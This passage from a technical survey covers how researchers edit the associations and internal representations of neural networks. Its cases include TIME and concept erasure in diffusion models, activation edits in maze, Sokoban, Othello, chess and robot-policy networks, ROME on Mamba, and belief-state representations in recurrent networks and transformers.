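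The TIME method takes a source caption such as "a pack of roses" and a destination caption such as "a pack of blue roses". The encoder produces a vector for "roses" in each caption, c from the source and c* from the destination. The vector c* reflects the colour because the encoder has mixed in the word "blue". The aim is to make the denoiser respond to c as it used to respond to c*.

Each cross-attention layer multiplies the text vectors by two matrices. One, W_K, determines which points of the image draw on a word, and the other, W_V, determines what they receive from it. (Attention researchers call the two results keys and values, but here both are outputs of a memory whose input is the text vector.) TIME replaces the first matrix with

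W_K′ = (λW_K + Σ W_K cᵢ* cᵢᵀ)(λI + Σ cᵢcᵢᵀ)⁻¹

where the sums run over the tokens of the source caption and I is the identity matrix. It updates W_V in the same way. This is the exact solution to the same kind of minimisation that DiffQuickFix performs. The edit changes all 16 cross-attention layers of Stable Diffusion 1.4, or 2.2 per cent of the denoiser's weights, in about 0.4 seconds.

With only one token, the formula shows how far an edit spreads. For any other text vector x, the output moves by the fraction

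xᵀc / (λ + |c|²)

of the gap between the old and new responses to c. Suppose an edit makes dogs green, all the vectors have length one, and "puppy" and "cat" overlap with "dog" by 0.8 and 0.6.

| Word | Overlap with "dog" | Share of the gap, λ = 0.1 | Share of the gap, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1.0 | 91% | 50% |
| puppy | 0.8 | 73% | 40% |
| cat | 0.6 | 55% | 30% |

The edit should turn puppies green but not cats, but the formula has no information about which words the edit should affect. Raising λ weakens the edit for every word in the same proportion, so it solves the problem only if the weaker edit still turns puppies green and no longer changes the colour of cats.

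Orgad and colleagues tested this kind of case. For the edit from "a dog" to "a green dog", the related captions include "a puppy", "a chihuahua" and "a pixel art of a dog". The neighbouring captions, whose images should not change, include "a cat", "a fox" and "a wolf". They generated 24 images for each caption and used CLIP to classify each image as closer to the original caption or to the version with the new attribute. The table gives the percentage of images with the desired result, averaged over 104 edits. The last column shows results for the unedited model when the caption states the new attribute wherever it should appear.

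| Captions | Unedited | TIME | Attribute stated in caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| The edited caption | 10.5 | 88.1 | 98.1 |
| Related captions | 12.3 | 69.0 | 94.7 |
| Neighbours | 90.1 | 68.3 | 90.1 |

The edit carries over to most related captions, but it also spoils more than a fifth of the neighbours' images. This side effect is larger than the "minimal" one the paper describes, although close neighbours are a demanding test and general image quality did not fall. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (2023) later built on the same formula and added terms for concepts that the edit should preserve.

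TIME can change a default only to something the generator can already produce. Its success on an edit correlated strongly (0.73) with how well the unedited model produced the new attribute when the caption stated it. Santurkar and colleagues' classifier edits had a similar limit.

The researchers also edited assumptions about gender. For the caption "A photo of a CEO", only 4 per cent of the unedited model's images showed women. They adjusted λ separately for each of 35 professions, aiming for equal numbers of men and women, and the average imbalance fell by about half. On new captions, the share of women among CEOs rose to 35.2 per cent. Among teachers it fell from 84.8 to 35.2 per cent, well below the 50 per cent target. Some edits also affected other professions. For example, the edit to show more women as software developers also produced more female CEOs.

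Explicit information in the caption still overrode the edited defaults. After an edit towards men, captions that specified a woman in a given profession still produced women 99.7 per cent of the time. An edit for "physician" also affected surgeons and neurologists, but "a pregnant doctor" still produced only women. This is a reason to call the state an assumption, since a fixed response to the word "doctor" would not adjust to the rest of the caption.

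### What the image network holds and what it is told

DiffQuickFix edits the text encoder and leaves the denoiser's weights unchanged. After the edit, the encoder passes "Van Gogh" to the denoiser as something close to "painting". This changes the images generated from the prompt without changing what the denoiser has learned.

Basu and colleagues edited the encoder to replace the Eiffel Tower with the Taj Mahal, but the tower still appeared when a caption asked for the scenery of Paris. The edit changed what the name "Eiffel Tower" produced but not the association between Paris and the tower. After they removed Van Gogh's style, the caption "Starry Night painting" could still bring it back, because the caption shares no words with the artist's name.

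Swapping encoders also shows that editing an encoder does not change the knowledge held in the image network. Lee and colleagues put their edited CLIP encoder into FLUX, where it suppressed the unwanted concepts even though nobody had edited FLUX's image network. Kumar and colleagues point out that a user can undo an edit to an encoder by putting the original encoder back.

Some encoder edits may still reach the association. The vector for "roses" may already carry redness when it leaves the encoder, in which case the encoder holds part of the assumption and can properly be edited to change it. *Implicit Priors Editing in Stable Diffusion via Targeted Token Adjustment* (2024) changes the default colour of roses by editing only the vector for the word "rose" before it enters the encoder's layers, which is 768 numbers in Stable Diffusion 1.4. It reports a score of 93.2 per cent, compared with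 87.2 for earlier methods. But the edit cannot affect a caption that leads to roses without using the word. If such a small edit scores best on these tests, they are a poor guide to whether anything about roses has changed elsewhere in the generator.

TIME is a mixed case because it edits the denoiser's weights, but only in the matrices that take the caption as input. It changes these matrices so that their output for "roses" matches their previous output for "blue roses", and leaves the layers that produce the petals unchanged. Captions such as "a Valentine's Day bouquet" would be a useful test, because they suggest roses without naming them.

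The best evidence that an image network applies its own associations comes from cases where its images contradict the caption. When a user asks FLUX for a white stop sign, it usually generates a red one. Mazur and colleagues traced the cause to two sets of features in the caption branch. Those active on the words "stop sign" strengthen a feature for red in the image branch and those active on "white" weaken it, but the first effect is stronger. Across eight captions of this kind, the unedited network generated the requested colour in 36.2 per cent of images. Suppressing the red feature alone raised this to 56.2 per cent, and also suppressing three of its sources in the caption branch raised it to 82.1 per cent.

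Three sources chosen without a trace, by how often they were active together with the red feature, did almost as well (76.7 per cent, not a significant difference), but suppressing them destroyed the object in 21.7 per cent of images, compared with 13.8 per cent for the traced sources. The traced sources failed completely on blue strawberries, where suppressing them destroyed the strawberry in all 30 images. Redness seems to be part of how the network represents a strawberry, so removing the colour also removes the fruit. These edits changed only activations, so the assumption remained in the weights. They also do not show where the assumption originated, since the encoder may have linked stop signs with red before FLUX's own layers did.

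### Whether a removed concept is gone

The same distinction matters for removing a concept permanently. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) contrasts methods that steer a generator away from a concept with methods that make the generator less able to produce it. The paper tests seven methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. After most of them, an ordinary caption no longer produced the concept, but other kinds of input, such as part of a picture, could often bring it back. Closed-form edits of the cross-attention layers were among the easiest to get around, as one would expect if they mainly change how the denoiser responds to a concept's name. Later training can also bring a concept back, and *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) criticises existing methods for paying little attention to whether a removal lasts.

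Methods that removed a concept more thoroughly also did more damage to unrelated concepts. After the closed-form edit from *Unified Concept Editing*, a classifier recognised unrelated concepts in 75.0 per cent of the images meant to show them. After training that directly reduced the probability of the unwanted concept, which was one of the hardest methods to reverse, the figure was 52.2 per cent. Lu and colleagues add that it is often unclear what a perfect removal should do, for example whether a generator that has lost Van Gogh's style should also lose the related style of Edvard Munch.

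## Editing what game-playing and navigating networks represent

In networks that play games or navigate mazes, researchers have mainly changed activations to edit how the network represents its current situation, whereas most edits to image generators change stored associations. Games suit such experiments because anyone who knows the rules can work out what the network should do if the position were different.

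### Moving the cheese in a maze

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a convolutional network with 15 layers and 3.5 million weights, which Langosco and others trained to find a piece of cheese in a maze. At each step the network receives a picture of the whole maze and either moves one square or stays put. During training the cheese was always in the five-by-five region at the top right, so going to the cheese and going to the corner earned much the same reward.

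When the cheese can be anywhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the corner. Mini and colleagues examined 5,239 mazes in which the two routes split at a "decision square". The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them. Three distances predicted its choice with 82.4 per cent accuracy: the distance from the cheese to the corner, the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. Straight-line distance should not affect an agent that only minimizes steps, so the agent may be more likely to go to cheese that looks close, however long the path. Mini and colleagues are less confident of this effect.

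About halfway through, the network represents the maze as 128 channels, each a grid of 16 by 16 activations, for a total of 32,768 activations. The researchers picked out by eye 11 channels whose activity followed the cheese when they moved it. They then replaced the activations in these channels with ones recorded in another maze. If the channels carry only the location of the cheese, a swap between two mazes with the cheese in the same place should have no effect, even if the walls differ. Across 200 mazes, such swaps changed the most likely action at the decision square in 11 per cent of cases, compared with 40 per cent for swaps from mazes with the cheese elsewhere. The 40 per cent figure doesn't measure how often the edit succeeded, because the same next move can be right for both the old and new locations.

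A smaller experiment on 30 mazes used 11 other channels, chosen at random, as a control. The table gives the average change in the probabilities of the agent's actions.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Only the cheese channels had a larger effect when the cheese was elsewhere. However, about 70 per cent of their effect remained when the cheese was in the same place, so these channels probably also carry information about other parts of the maze.

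Mini and colleagues next wrote a location into the network by hand. They set a single activation in channel 55 to 5.5, at the grid point corresponding to a chosen square, and let the rest of the calculation continue. The agent often went to that square and ignored the real cheese. To measure the effect, they took the cheese out of the maze and scored the direct route to each square:

path score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

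Here p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of the correct move at each of the n steps. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the average score was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. Putting real cheese on the square worked better than either. The scores make the edits look more alike than they are. If every step has the same probability, a score of 0.647 means a 1.3 per cent chance of walking ten squares without a wrong move or a pause, and 0.695 means 2.6 per cent. (The agent may still arrive after a detour.)

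Mini and colleagues conclude from the shortfall that other parts of the network also track the cheese. The eleven channels partly duplicate one another, and using a larger value in one did not make up for leaving the others unedited. If the network has more copies elsewhere, the edit does not change them, and later layers receive conflicting information about the cheese.

Alternatively, the edit may imitate real cheese poorly. Real cheese produces a pattern of different strengths across several channels and perhaps several grid points, while the edit sets one point in each channel to a round number. The researchers could distinguish these explanations by copying all eleven channels from a run with real cheese on the target square. If the score then matched that of real cheese, there would be no need to assume more copies.

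The edits also worked less well for squares far from the route to the top right corner. The network's tendency to go to that corner is a stored association, and changing the represented location of the cheese does not remove it.

### Changing a plan in Sokoban

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) edited an agent's plans instead of its goal. Their agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which it must push four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight grid. It cannot pull boxes, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. The agent is a recurrent convolutional network that makes three passes through its three layers before each move. Its designers gave it no model of how moves change the board, so any planning it does is learned.

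The researchers looked for two concepts, each defined for a single square:

- the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, or "never"
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, or "never".

Both depend on what the agent goes on to do, so the researchers could label the squares only after each game had ended. They then trained linear probes to predict the labels from the 32 activations that one layer holds for a square. Such a probe has only 160 weights, too few to work out a route by itself. Adding the activations for the eight neighbouring squares hardly improved the predictions, which suggests that the network stores its plan for a square in that square's own activations. The predictions for a whole board form a map of arrows, most of which join into routes from boxes to targets. The map became more accurate when the researchers made the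 agent wait five steps before its first move.

To change the plan, they added a probe's weight vector w for the desired label to the activations g at a square:

g′ = g + w

The experiment used levels designed with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a longer one. The edit marked squares on the short route as "never" and added the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. The edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. The table gives the success rate over 200 levels for each kind of route, alongside the rate for random vectors of similar length.

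| Edited layer | Agent's route | Random vectors | Box's route | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors succeeded surprisingly often, though their results varied widely, so merely disturbing the short route is sometimes enough to send the agent along the long one. The probes' vectors did better at every layer, and the agent's map of arrows changed to show the long route.

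This edit changes something closer to an intention than to a belief about the board. The short route is still open, and the edit doesn't represent a wall across it. "Never" is a prediction about the agent's own future, which the agent makes true by acting on it.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found a clearer division in another network of the same design. Of its 96 channels, 59 hold the planned movements of the agent and the boxes, and 8 others mainly mark where the targets are, though some mark boxes or the agent. They could edit the plan channels without probes. Editing the channels for box movements produced the intended change of action in 86.3 per cent of cases, compared with 82.5 per cent using a probe. For the agent's own movements, editing the channels worked in 53.2 per cent of cases and using a probe in 20.7 per cent. They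 report no such scores for the 8 position channels, although editing those would come closer to changing where the agent takes the targets to be.

They also edited the network's weights. The network builds its plan one square at a time, using small filters that extend a path forward from a box or backward from a target. These filters store a rule about how the world works that is the same in every level, for example that a box pushed to the right ends up one square to the right. Multiplying the filters by 1.4 enabled a network trained on 10-by-10 boards to solve a 40-by-40 level, because longer paths no longer faded. This result covers only one level, and the edit strengthened the rule without changing its content. A stricter test would rewrite the filters so that the agent planned as if boxes slid two squares at a time.

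### A board that the network never sees

In Othello, a player places a disc so that it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Whether a move is legal depends on the colours of many discs, which a list of past moves does not include. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained Othello-GPT, an eight-layer GPT-type transformer, on the move lists of 20 million games in which the moves were random but legal. The network was never given the board or the rules, yet its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time. A version trained without the games that began with one particular opening move, out of the four possible, was almost as accurate, so memorised games do not explain the result.

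Probes with two layers could read the contents of each square from the activations with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. To test whether the network uses this information, Li and colleagues chose one disc and adjusted the activations until the probe's output for it changed to the other colour. If the altered board had nine legal moves, for example, they compared these with the network's nine most probable moves and counted each wrong or missing move as an error. The edit reduced the average number of errors per board from 2.68 to 0.12. Each wrong move leaves one legal move missing, so 0.12 errors means one wrong move in about 17 positions. The edit worked even better on boards that no legal game can produce, with an average of 0.06 errors.

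Editing one layer was not enough. In an example from Li and colleagues, the next layer changed the disc back to its original colour. The network can recompute that colour because attention still draws on the activations for earlier moves, which the edit has not changed. The researchers therefore repeated the edit at five layers in a row, after which the later layers no longer reversed it.

Linear probes trained to classify discs in Othello-GPT as black or white had error rates above 20 per cent. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the network instead represents each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" was up to 99.6 per cent accurate. Adding one vector at each layer could then flip a disc, with an average of 0.10 errors,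 or erase it, with an average of 0.02. Someone who probed only for black and white could easily have concluded that there was no such simple direction to edit.

Nanda and colleagues also found a sign that the network has another way to predict legal moves besides using its representation of the board. From about the middle of the game, the legal moves could often be read from an earlier layer than the full board could. Late in the game few squares are empty and most of them are legal, so simpler rules may be enough. But editing the board representation still worked in these positions, with 0.112 errors, so the network seems to use both methods.

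Later work has extended the result. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and found that all seven learned the board's layout. *MetaOthello* (2026) trained transformers on games with different rules. Editing a transformer's representation of one game's board worked almost as well with a probe trained on another game as with the game's own probe, even when the two probes' directions were only moderately similar.

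Othello-GPT is the best case for treating an activation edit as a belief edit. The edited activations represent the board, can represent it falsely, and change many predictions in the way the rules require. The network was not trained to win, so a goal of winning cannot explain these changes. This also means Othello-GPT cannot show how a representation of the board would combine with different goals.

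### Chess networks that do not act on what they represent

A network does not always use the board state that a probe can read from it. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 transformers on lists of chess moves and played them against opponents designed to provoke illegal moves. Most of the networks made an illegal move in nearly every game against at least one of these opponents. One opponent chose the moves that made a board probe most inaccurate, but it was sometimes less effective than an opponent that played the network's own preferred moves. In networks trained on the largest collections of games, at most 19 per cent of the illegal moves provoked by the probe-targeting opponent would have been legal on the board that the probe read, so the probe usually had the relevant part of the board right.

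Balogh and Jelasity conclude that these board states have no causal role in most of the networks' predictions. This conflicts less with the Othello results than it seems to, because they did not edit the board states and they probed the last layer, by which point a network may have finished using them. The edits to Othello-GPT started in the middle layers.

Leela Chess Zero, the strongest neural chess engine, receives the board itself as input. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) describes its move-choosing network as a transformer with 15 layers and about 109 million weights that treats each square as a token. Jenner and others showed in 2024 that the network represents later moves in a winning line and relies on them. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek worked out which move the network would choose if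 it stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which stopping at a middle layer gave the winning move but the full network chose a different, usually quieter one.

In puzzles the network failed to solve, the look-ahead worked much as it did in those it solved, but the late layers increasingly favoured safety over attack. When Sandmann and colleagues steered the activations against this preference, the network played the winning move in 71.7 per cent of the puzzles. In 97 per cent of cases, the network rated its winning chances higher after the correct move than after the move it chose. However, it makes each estimate from the position after the move, so this does not prove that the comparison was available to it when it chose.

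A network can choose a wrong move even when it represents the board correctly. In these puzzles, the error comes from a preference that acts after the board is represented, so editing that representation would not help.

### Whether the cheese channels hold a belief or a goal

Activity in channel 55 at a given square could mean that the cheese is there or that the agent should go there. Mini and colleagues call the channels goal representations. But the agent they studied was rewarded only for reaching cheese, so a belief about the cheese's location and a goal of going there would have nearly the same effects.

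One of their own experiments suggests that the edit changes a belief about where the cheese is, rather than a desire for it. They recorded the network's activations in a maze with and without cheese, and called the difference a "cheese vector". Subtracting this vector made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese, and in most of the mazes they show, the agent behaved as if the cheese were hidden. A vector from one maze also worked in another, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of the same place. A weaker desire for cheese should reduce the agent's interest wherever the cheese is, whereas this edit removes information about one location. Building the subtraction permanently into the weights would therefore make little sense, since it would hide cheese in one part of every maze.

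They also made a vector for the top right corner by comparing a maze with a version in which the agent could get further into the corner. Adding this vector drew the agent to the corner, and they suggest that it raises the priority of going there, which would make it a goal edit. But the two mazes differ in their walls, so the vector might instead represent an open path, which would be a belief about the maze.

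Retraining the later layers with cheese punished, then writing cheese into an empty square, would not show whether the channels originally held a belief or a goal. If the agent avoided the square, it would seem to have a belief about the cheese and a new attitude to it. But the result would be the same if the channels had originally held a goal, because retraining could teach the later layers to steer the agent away from wherever a signal that follows the cheese points. A better test needs a network with fixed weights whose goal changes between runs.

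A vision-language-action model is a robot policy that receives camera images and a written instruction, and outputs movements for a robot arm. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) examined three such models. Suppose an apple is on the left, a banana is on the right, and the instruction is to pick up the apple. The researchers copied activations into runs like this from runs in which the instruction, the positions of the fruit, or both were different. The arm's next movement then depends on what the copied activations represent.

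| Difference in the second run | If they represent where things are | If they represent which object to pick up | If they represent where to reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction and positions | reaches right | reaches right | reaches left |
| Instruction only | reaches left | reaches right | reaches right |
| Positions only | reaches right | reaches left | reaches right |

In the first row, for example, the second run has the banana on the left and an instruction to pick it up, so the arm reaches left in both runs. Copying only the positions makes the network in the first run represent the apple as being on the right. Copying only the choice of object sends the arm to the banana, which is on the right in that run. Copying only the place to reach changes nothing.

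All three patterns appeared. In early layers, the image tokens encoded where the objects were, and the token for the fruit's name encoded which one to pick up. Later layers combined the two into a place to reach, mostly at the text tokens. The part of the model that generates movements depended mainly on a band of one to three layers. In that band, the swap in the first row moved the arm's path by at most 2.2 per cent of the distance towards the other path. These models therefore have something like a belief, something like a goal and a target computed from both, and researchers can change each one separately. The evidence covers only the start of each task, with 13 pairs of objects and two positions.

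The same design would work in a maze. Researchers could train an agent in mazes that contain both cheese and a key, with the colour of the border showing which one earns the reward. If channels like channel 55 represent the cheese's location, they should stay active at the cheese when the agent is seeking the key, and editing them then should not affect its route. If they represent the goal, their activity should move to the key. In the original agent, they could be either the first or the last of the three states in the robots, because its goal is always the cheese.

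An edit can also change behaviour by altering a state that is neither a belief nor a goal. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) activated neurons associated with words such as "up" and "slow", which changed the height or speed of a robot arm's movements. *ManipScope* (2026) recommends checking which target an edited arm moves towards, instead of treating any change in movement as evidence about goals.

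Even when an edit changes behaviour in the expected direction, it can be unclear what the edit changed. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) recorded a robot policy's activations during one task and inserted them at every step while it did another. One model, π0.5, followed the recorded path in 99.6 per cent of 1,968 episodes, although two others did so only slightly more than half the time. In tests on a real arm, the researchers moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its recorded position. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the old position and closed on the wrong block or on empty air.

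Grant and colleagues take this as evidence of a stored movement tied to fixed coordinates. A false belief that the object was still in its old position would also make the arm close on empty space. Starting the arm from a different posture would help to distinguish the two, because a belief should produce a new path to the old position, while a stored movement should repeat the old path and miss that position. The edit would have to exclude the layers that output the movement, since replacing those at every step could make the arm repeat the old movement regardless of what the earlier layers represent.

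A belief should also change when the agent can see that it is false. Researchers cannot test the maze network for this, because it chooses each move from the current picture alone and they reapply the edit every time. The Sokoban agent carries activations from one step to the next, so researchers could write a false target into its position channels once and measure how many steps the target lasts while the picture contradicts it.

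## Recurrent, state-space and graph networks

The Sokoban agent is a recurrent network. It has no attention and lacks the feed-forward layers that ROME edits in language models. Researchers designed locate-then-edit for transformers, and some of its assumptions may hold only for that architecture. The cleanest way to test this is to edit a language model with a different architecture. Its output is still text, so if an edit fails, the architecture is the likely cause.

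### Facts in a language model without attention

Mamba is a state-space model, a kind of recurrent network that keeps a running summary in a fixed-size state. It stacks copies of a single block that replaces both attention and feed-forward layers. The block processes each token in three steps.

1. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix W_a, mixes the result with those of the three tokens before it, and adds the mixture to the state. It then computes a vector s from the state.
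2. It uses a second matrix, W_g, to compute a gate g from the token's own vector.
3. It multiplies s by g, entry by entry, converts the product with a third matrix, W_o, and adds the result to the running total that goes to the next block.

In simplified form, the state changes with each token as follows:

new state = A × old state + B × new input

A and B depend on the current token, so the network can keep more of the past at some tokens than at others. If A stayed at 0.9, a token's contribution would shrink to about 35 per cent after ten more tokens, whereas an attention layer can use the earlier token directly.

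In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sharma, Atkinson and Bau traced 400 facts in Mamba-2.8b and in Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of similar size. They corrupted each input by replacing its subject with another, such as Michael Jordan with Pelé in "Michael Jordan professionally played". Unlike adding noise to the subject, this keeps the input a natural sentence.

The two sites known from GPT models also appeared here, one at the last token of the subject in early-to-middle layers and the other at the end of the prompt in later layers. The division between them was sharper than in Pythia. Restoring an activation had a strong effect at the subject's last token and little at the end of the prompt until about layer 46, after which the pattern reversed.

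The roles of the components inside each block were less clear. In GPT models, feed-forward layers matter at the early site and attention at the late one. Mamba's vector s, like attention, mattered only at the late site, but no component mattered only at the early site. The gate had more effect at the early site than at the late one, but the effect was very weak. The block's full output, after W_o, mattered at both sites. The trace therefore identified a token and a range of layers, but didn't clearly show which matrix to edit.

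Sharma and colleagues therefore applied ROME to each of the three matrices, layer by layer, using 2,000 false facts from CounterFact. Editing any of them worked well across a range of early and middle layers. Edits to W_o gave the best results overall, generalising better than the others with similar locality. Edits to W_g suddenly failed at some middle layers, although W_g had looked promising because the gate's effect was concentrated at the subject. Edits to W_a in early layers carried over poorly to reworded prompts.

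Edits to W_o and W_g became less effective after about layer 43, close to where the subject's last token stops affecting the output. Tracing was therefore fairly good at identifying the range of layers to edit but poor at identifying the matrix. The results also show that ROME needs a matrix that receives a recognisable key for the subject, such as W_o, but that this matrix need not be in a feed-forward layer. The evidence comes from a single Mamba model.

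In a transformer, researchers can block information flow between two chosen tokens by switching off the attention between them. Mamba has no exact counterpart to this, because it mixes each token with its neighbours and then applies a non-linear step, so researchers cannot cleanly subtract what one token passed to another. Sharma and colleagues instead replaced a token's contribution with an average one, which hides the token from all later tokens at once. Recall suffered when they hid the subject in the earliest layers and again in layers 43 to 48. Layers 43 to 48 seem to pass information about the subject to later words, similar to what attention does in GPT models. However, this method cannot show which later token receives the information.

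Sharma and colleagues suggest that reading from left to right produces this pattern in any architecture, because a model cannot recognise the subject until the end of its name. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* provides a partial test, since its models do not have to work from left to right. These models also have an early site at the subject's last token, but it is weaker and recall is more spread out. Reading order may therefore sharpen the site without being its only cause.

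### Editing the running state

ROME changes Mamba's weights. Changing the running state would be an activation edit, because the state describes only the text the model has read so far. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) examined what such a state contributes in two models that combine recurrence with attention, Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B. These models store information about a text both in a recurrent state and in a cache, where the attention layers keep an entry for every token.

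The researchers let each model read a text, deleted one of its two memories, and then asked a question. When looking up items in a short dictionary or list, the models kept 64 to 98 per cent of their accuracy with only the cache, but got none right with only the recurrent state. When following instructions to answer in a particular language, they kept 70 to 80 per cent of their accuracy with only the state, but about 1 per cent with only the cache.

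Deleting a memory puts a network in a condition that never occurs in training, which could explain some of these failures. A second experiment avoided this problem by combining the cache from one text with the state from another. Each text had its own dictionary and language instruction. In at least 99 per cent of cases, the answer gave the value from the first text in the language specified in the second.

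A model with only the cache could correctly name French as the requested language and still answer in English, so asking a model what it was told is a poor test of whether an edit has changed its behavior. The recurrent state seems to blur separate items. After a list that included "bed", "pillow" and "dream", a model with only its recurrent state wrongly reported that "sleep" had been on the list. If the state holds a general impression of the text, it may contain no single entry that an editor could rewrite.

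This could matter more in a model without a cache. RWKV, another recurrent language model, compresses the whole past into one state of fixed size, and *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025) notes that this limits exact recall of earlier tokens. Xiao (2026), in *DREAMSTATE*, says that little research has treated that state as something to edit, and trains a diffusion model to generate and modify RWKV states.

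### Belief states

For networks that predict or act without seeing everything, probability theory specifies what a running summary ought to contain. A belief state is a probability distribution over the hidden states of the world, given everything observed so far. Each new observation changes it by Bayes' rule:

new b(i) ∝ P(observation | i) × Σ_j P(i | j) × old b(j)

Here b(i) is the probability that the world is in state i, and P(i | j) is the probability that it moves from state j to state i in one step. The sum predicts the world's current state, and the first factor corrects that prediction using the observation. The symbol ∝ means that the results must still be scaled to add up to one.

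Suppose a piece of cheese is behind the left or the right door, and at each step it switches doors with probability 0.1. An agent at the left door smells cheese with probability 0.8 if the cheese is there and 0.3 if it is not. The table shows the probability at each step that the cheese is on the left.

| Step | Observation | Predicted | After the observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | smell | 0.50 | 0.73 |
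| 2 | smell | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| 3 | no smell | 0.78 | 0.50 |

At the second step, the prediction is 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.27, or 0.68. Accounting for the smell means multiplying this by 0.8, which gives 0.55, and the remaining 0.32 by 0.3, which gives 0.10. Scaling the two results to sum to one gives a probability of 0.85 for the left door.

In a network that worked this way, the numbers in the last column would be a situation representation, since they change with every observation. The constants 0.1, 0.8 and 0.3 would be associations stored in the weights. An editor could make the agent believe the cheese is on the right by changing activations, but would have to change weights to make it treat the cheese as more likely to move.

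### Belief-like activity in recurrent networks

Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, asked whether recurrent networks develop belief states without being trained to. They used tasks from experiments on mice, in which an odour is followed by a reward 1.2 to 2.8 seconds later. In one version, 10 per cent of trials have no reward, so the probability that a reward is coming starts at 0.9. If none has come by the time half of the rewards normally would have, the probability falls to 0.45/0.55, or 0.82.

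The networks had 50 units and learned only to predict future reward from the sequence of odours and rewards. A linear probe then estimated the correct belief state, a distribution over 25 finely divided states, from their activations. It explained 61 per cent of the variation in the belief state in the version where the reward always came, and 67 per cent in the version where it sometimes did not. Before training, the figures were 38 and 41 per cent.

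Because untrained networks also scored high, a high probe score does not prove that a network has learned beliefs. A random recurrent network keeps traces of its recent inputs, and a probe can combine these traces into many different signals, including beliefs. The way activations changed over time was a better sign of learning. In the version with missing rewards, the correct belief returns to its resting state about 15 steps after an unrewarded odour. Most trained networks came close to this, while the best random networks took around 200 steps.

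Training does not always produce a full belief state. Networks with only two units predicted reward accurately, but their activations matched the beliefs much less closely. In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (Lambrechts, 2022), the statistical link between a network's activations and beliefs about things relevant to its choices strengthened during training, while the link to beliefs about irrelevant things weakened. *Hidden States as Value Gradients* (2026) proposes that a recurrent agent keeps only the part of the belief that its best action depends on.

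This selectiveness weakens the case for calling such states beliefs in Dennett's sense, where information is separate from any motive. Hennig and colleagues point out that a full belief state would serve any goal in the same surroundings, such as finding water when thirsty and food when hungry. A network trained for one reward doesn't have to keep information and motive separate, so editing its activations may change both.

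### The geometry of belief states

A belief about three hidden states is three probabilities that add up to one, so it corresponds to a point in a triangle. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained a small transformer on sequences from a random process with three hidden states. The correct beliefs for all possible sequences form a fractal in the triangle. When they fitted a linear map from the network's 64 activations to the triangle, the same fractal appeared.

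A second process made it possible to test whether the network represented only its next-token predictions, because many of the process's 36 belief states predict the same next token but different later ones. The distances between the network's representations matched the distances between belief states (R² = 0.95) much better than they matched the distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31), so the network had kept distinctions that affect only later tokens.

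Recurrent networks show the same geometry. Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, compared transformers with three kinds of recurrent network on three processes, two of which cannot be generated by any classical model with finitely many hidden states. The angles between beliefs recovered from transformers and from LSTMs, a common recurrent design, matched the theoretical angles with R² between 0.99 and 1.00. Untrained networks fit poorly. This is good evidence that the geometry comes from the prediction task and not from attention.

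The match is looser in more realistic settings. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) tests a language model trained on natural-looking text that depends on a hidden variable with eight values. The best layer gave an R² of 0.49. The most probable value read from that layer was correct 57.7 per cent of the time, compared with 76.2 per cent for an ideal observer.

These results show only that researchers can decode belief states. Shai and colleagues say they did not directly test whether the network uses its representations for Bayesian updating. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020) goes somewhat further for recurrent agents by comparing whole computations. The trained agents behaved almost exactly like ideal Bayesian agents, and the ideal agents could approximately simulate the trained agents' internal steps, but this comparison did not involve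 intervening on those steps.

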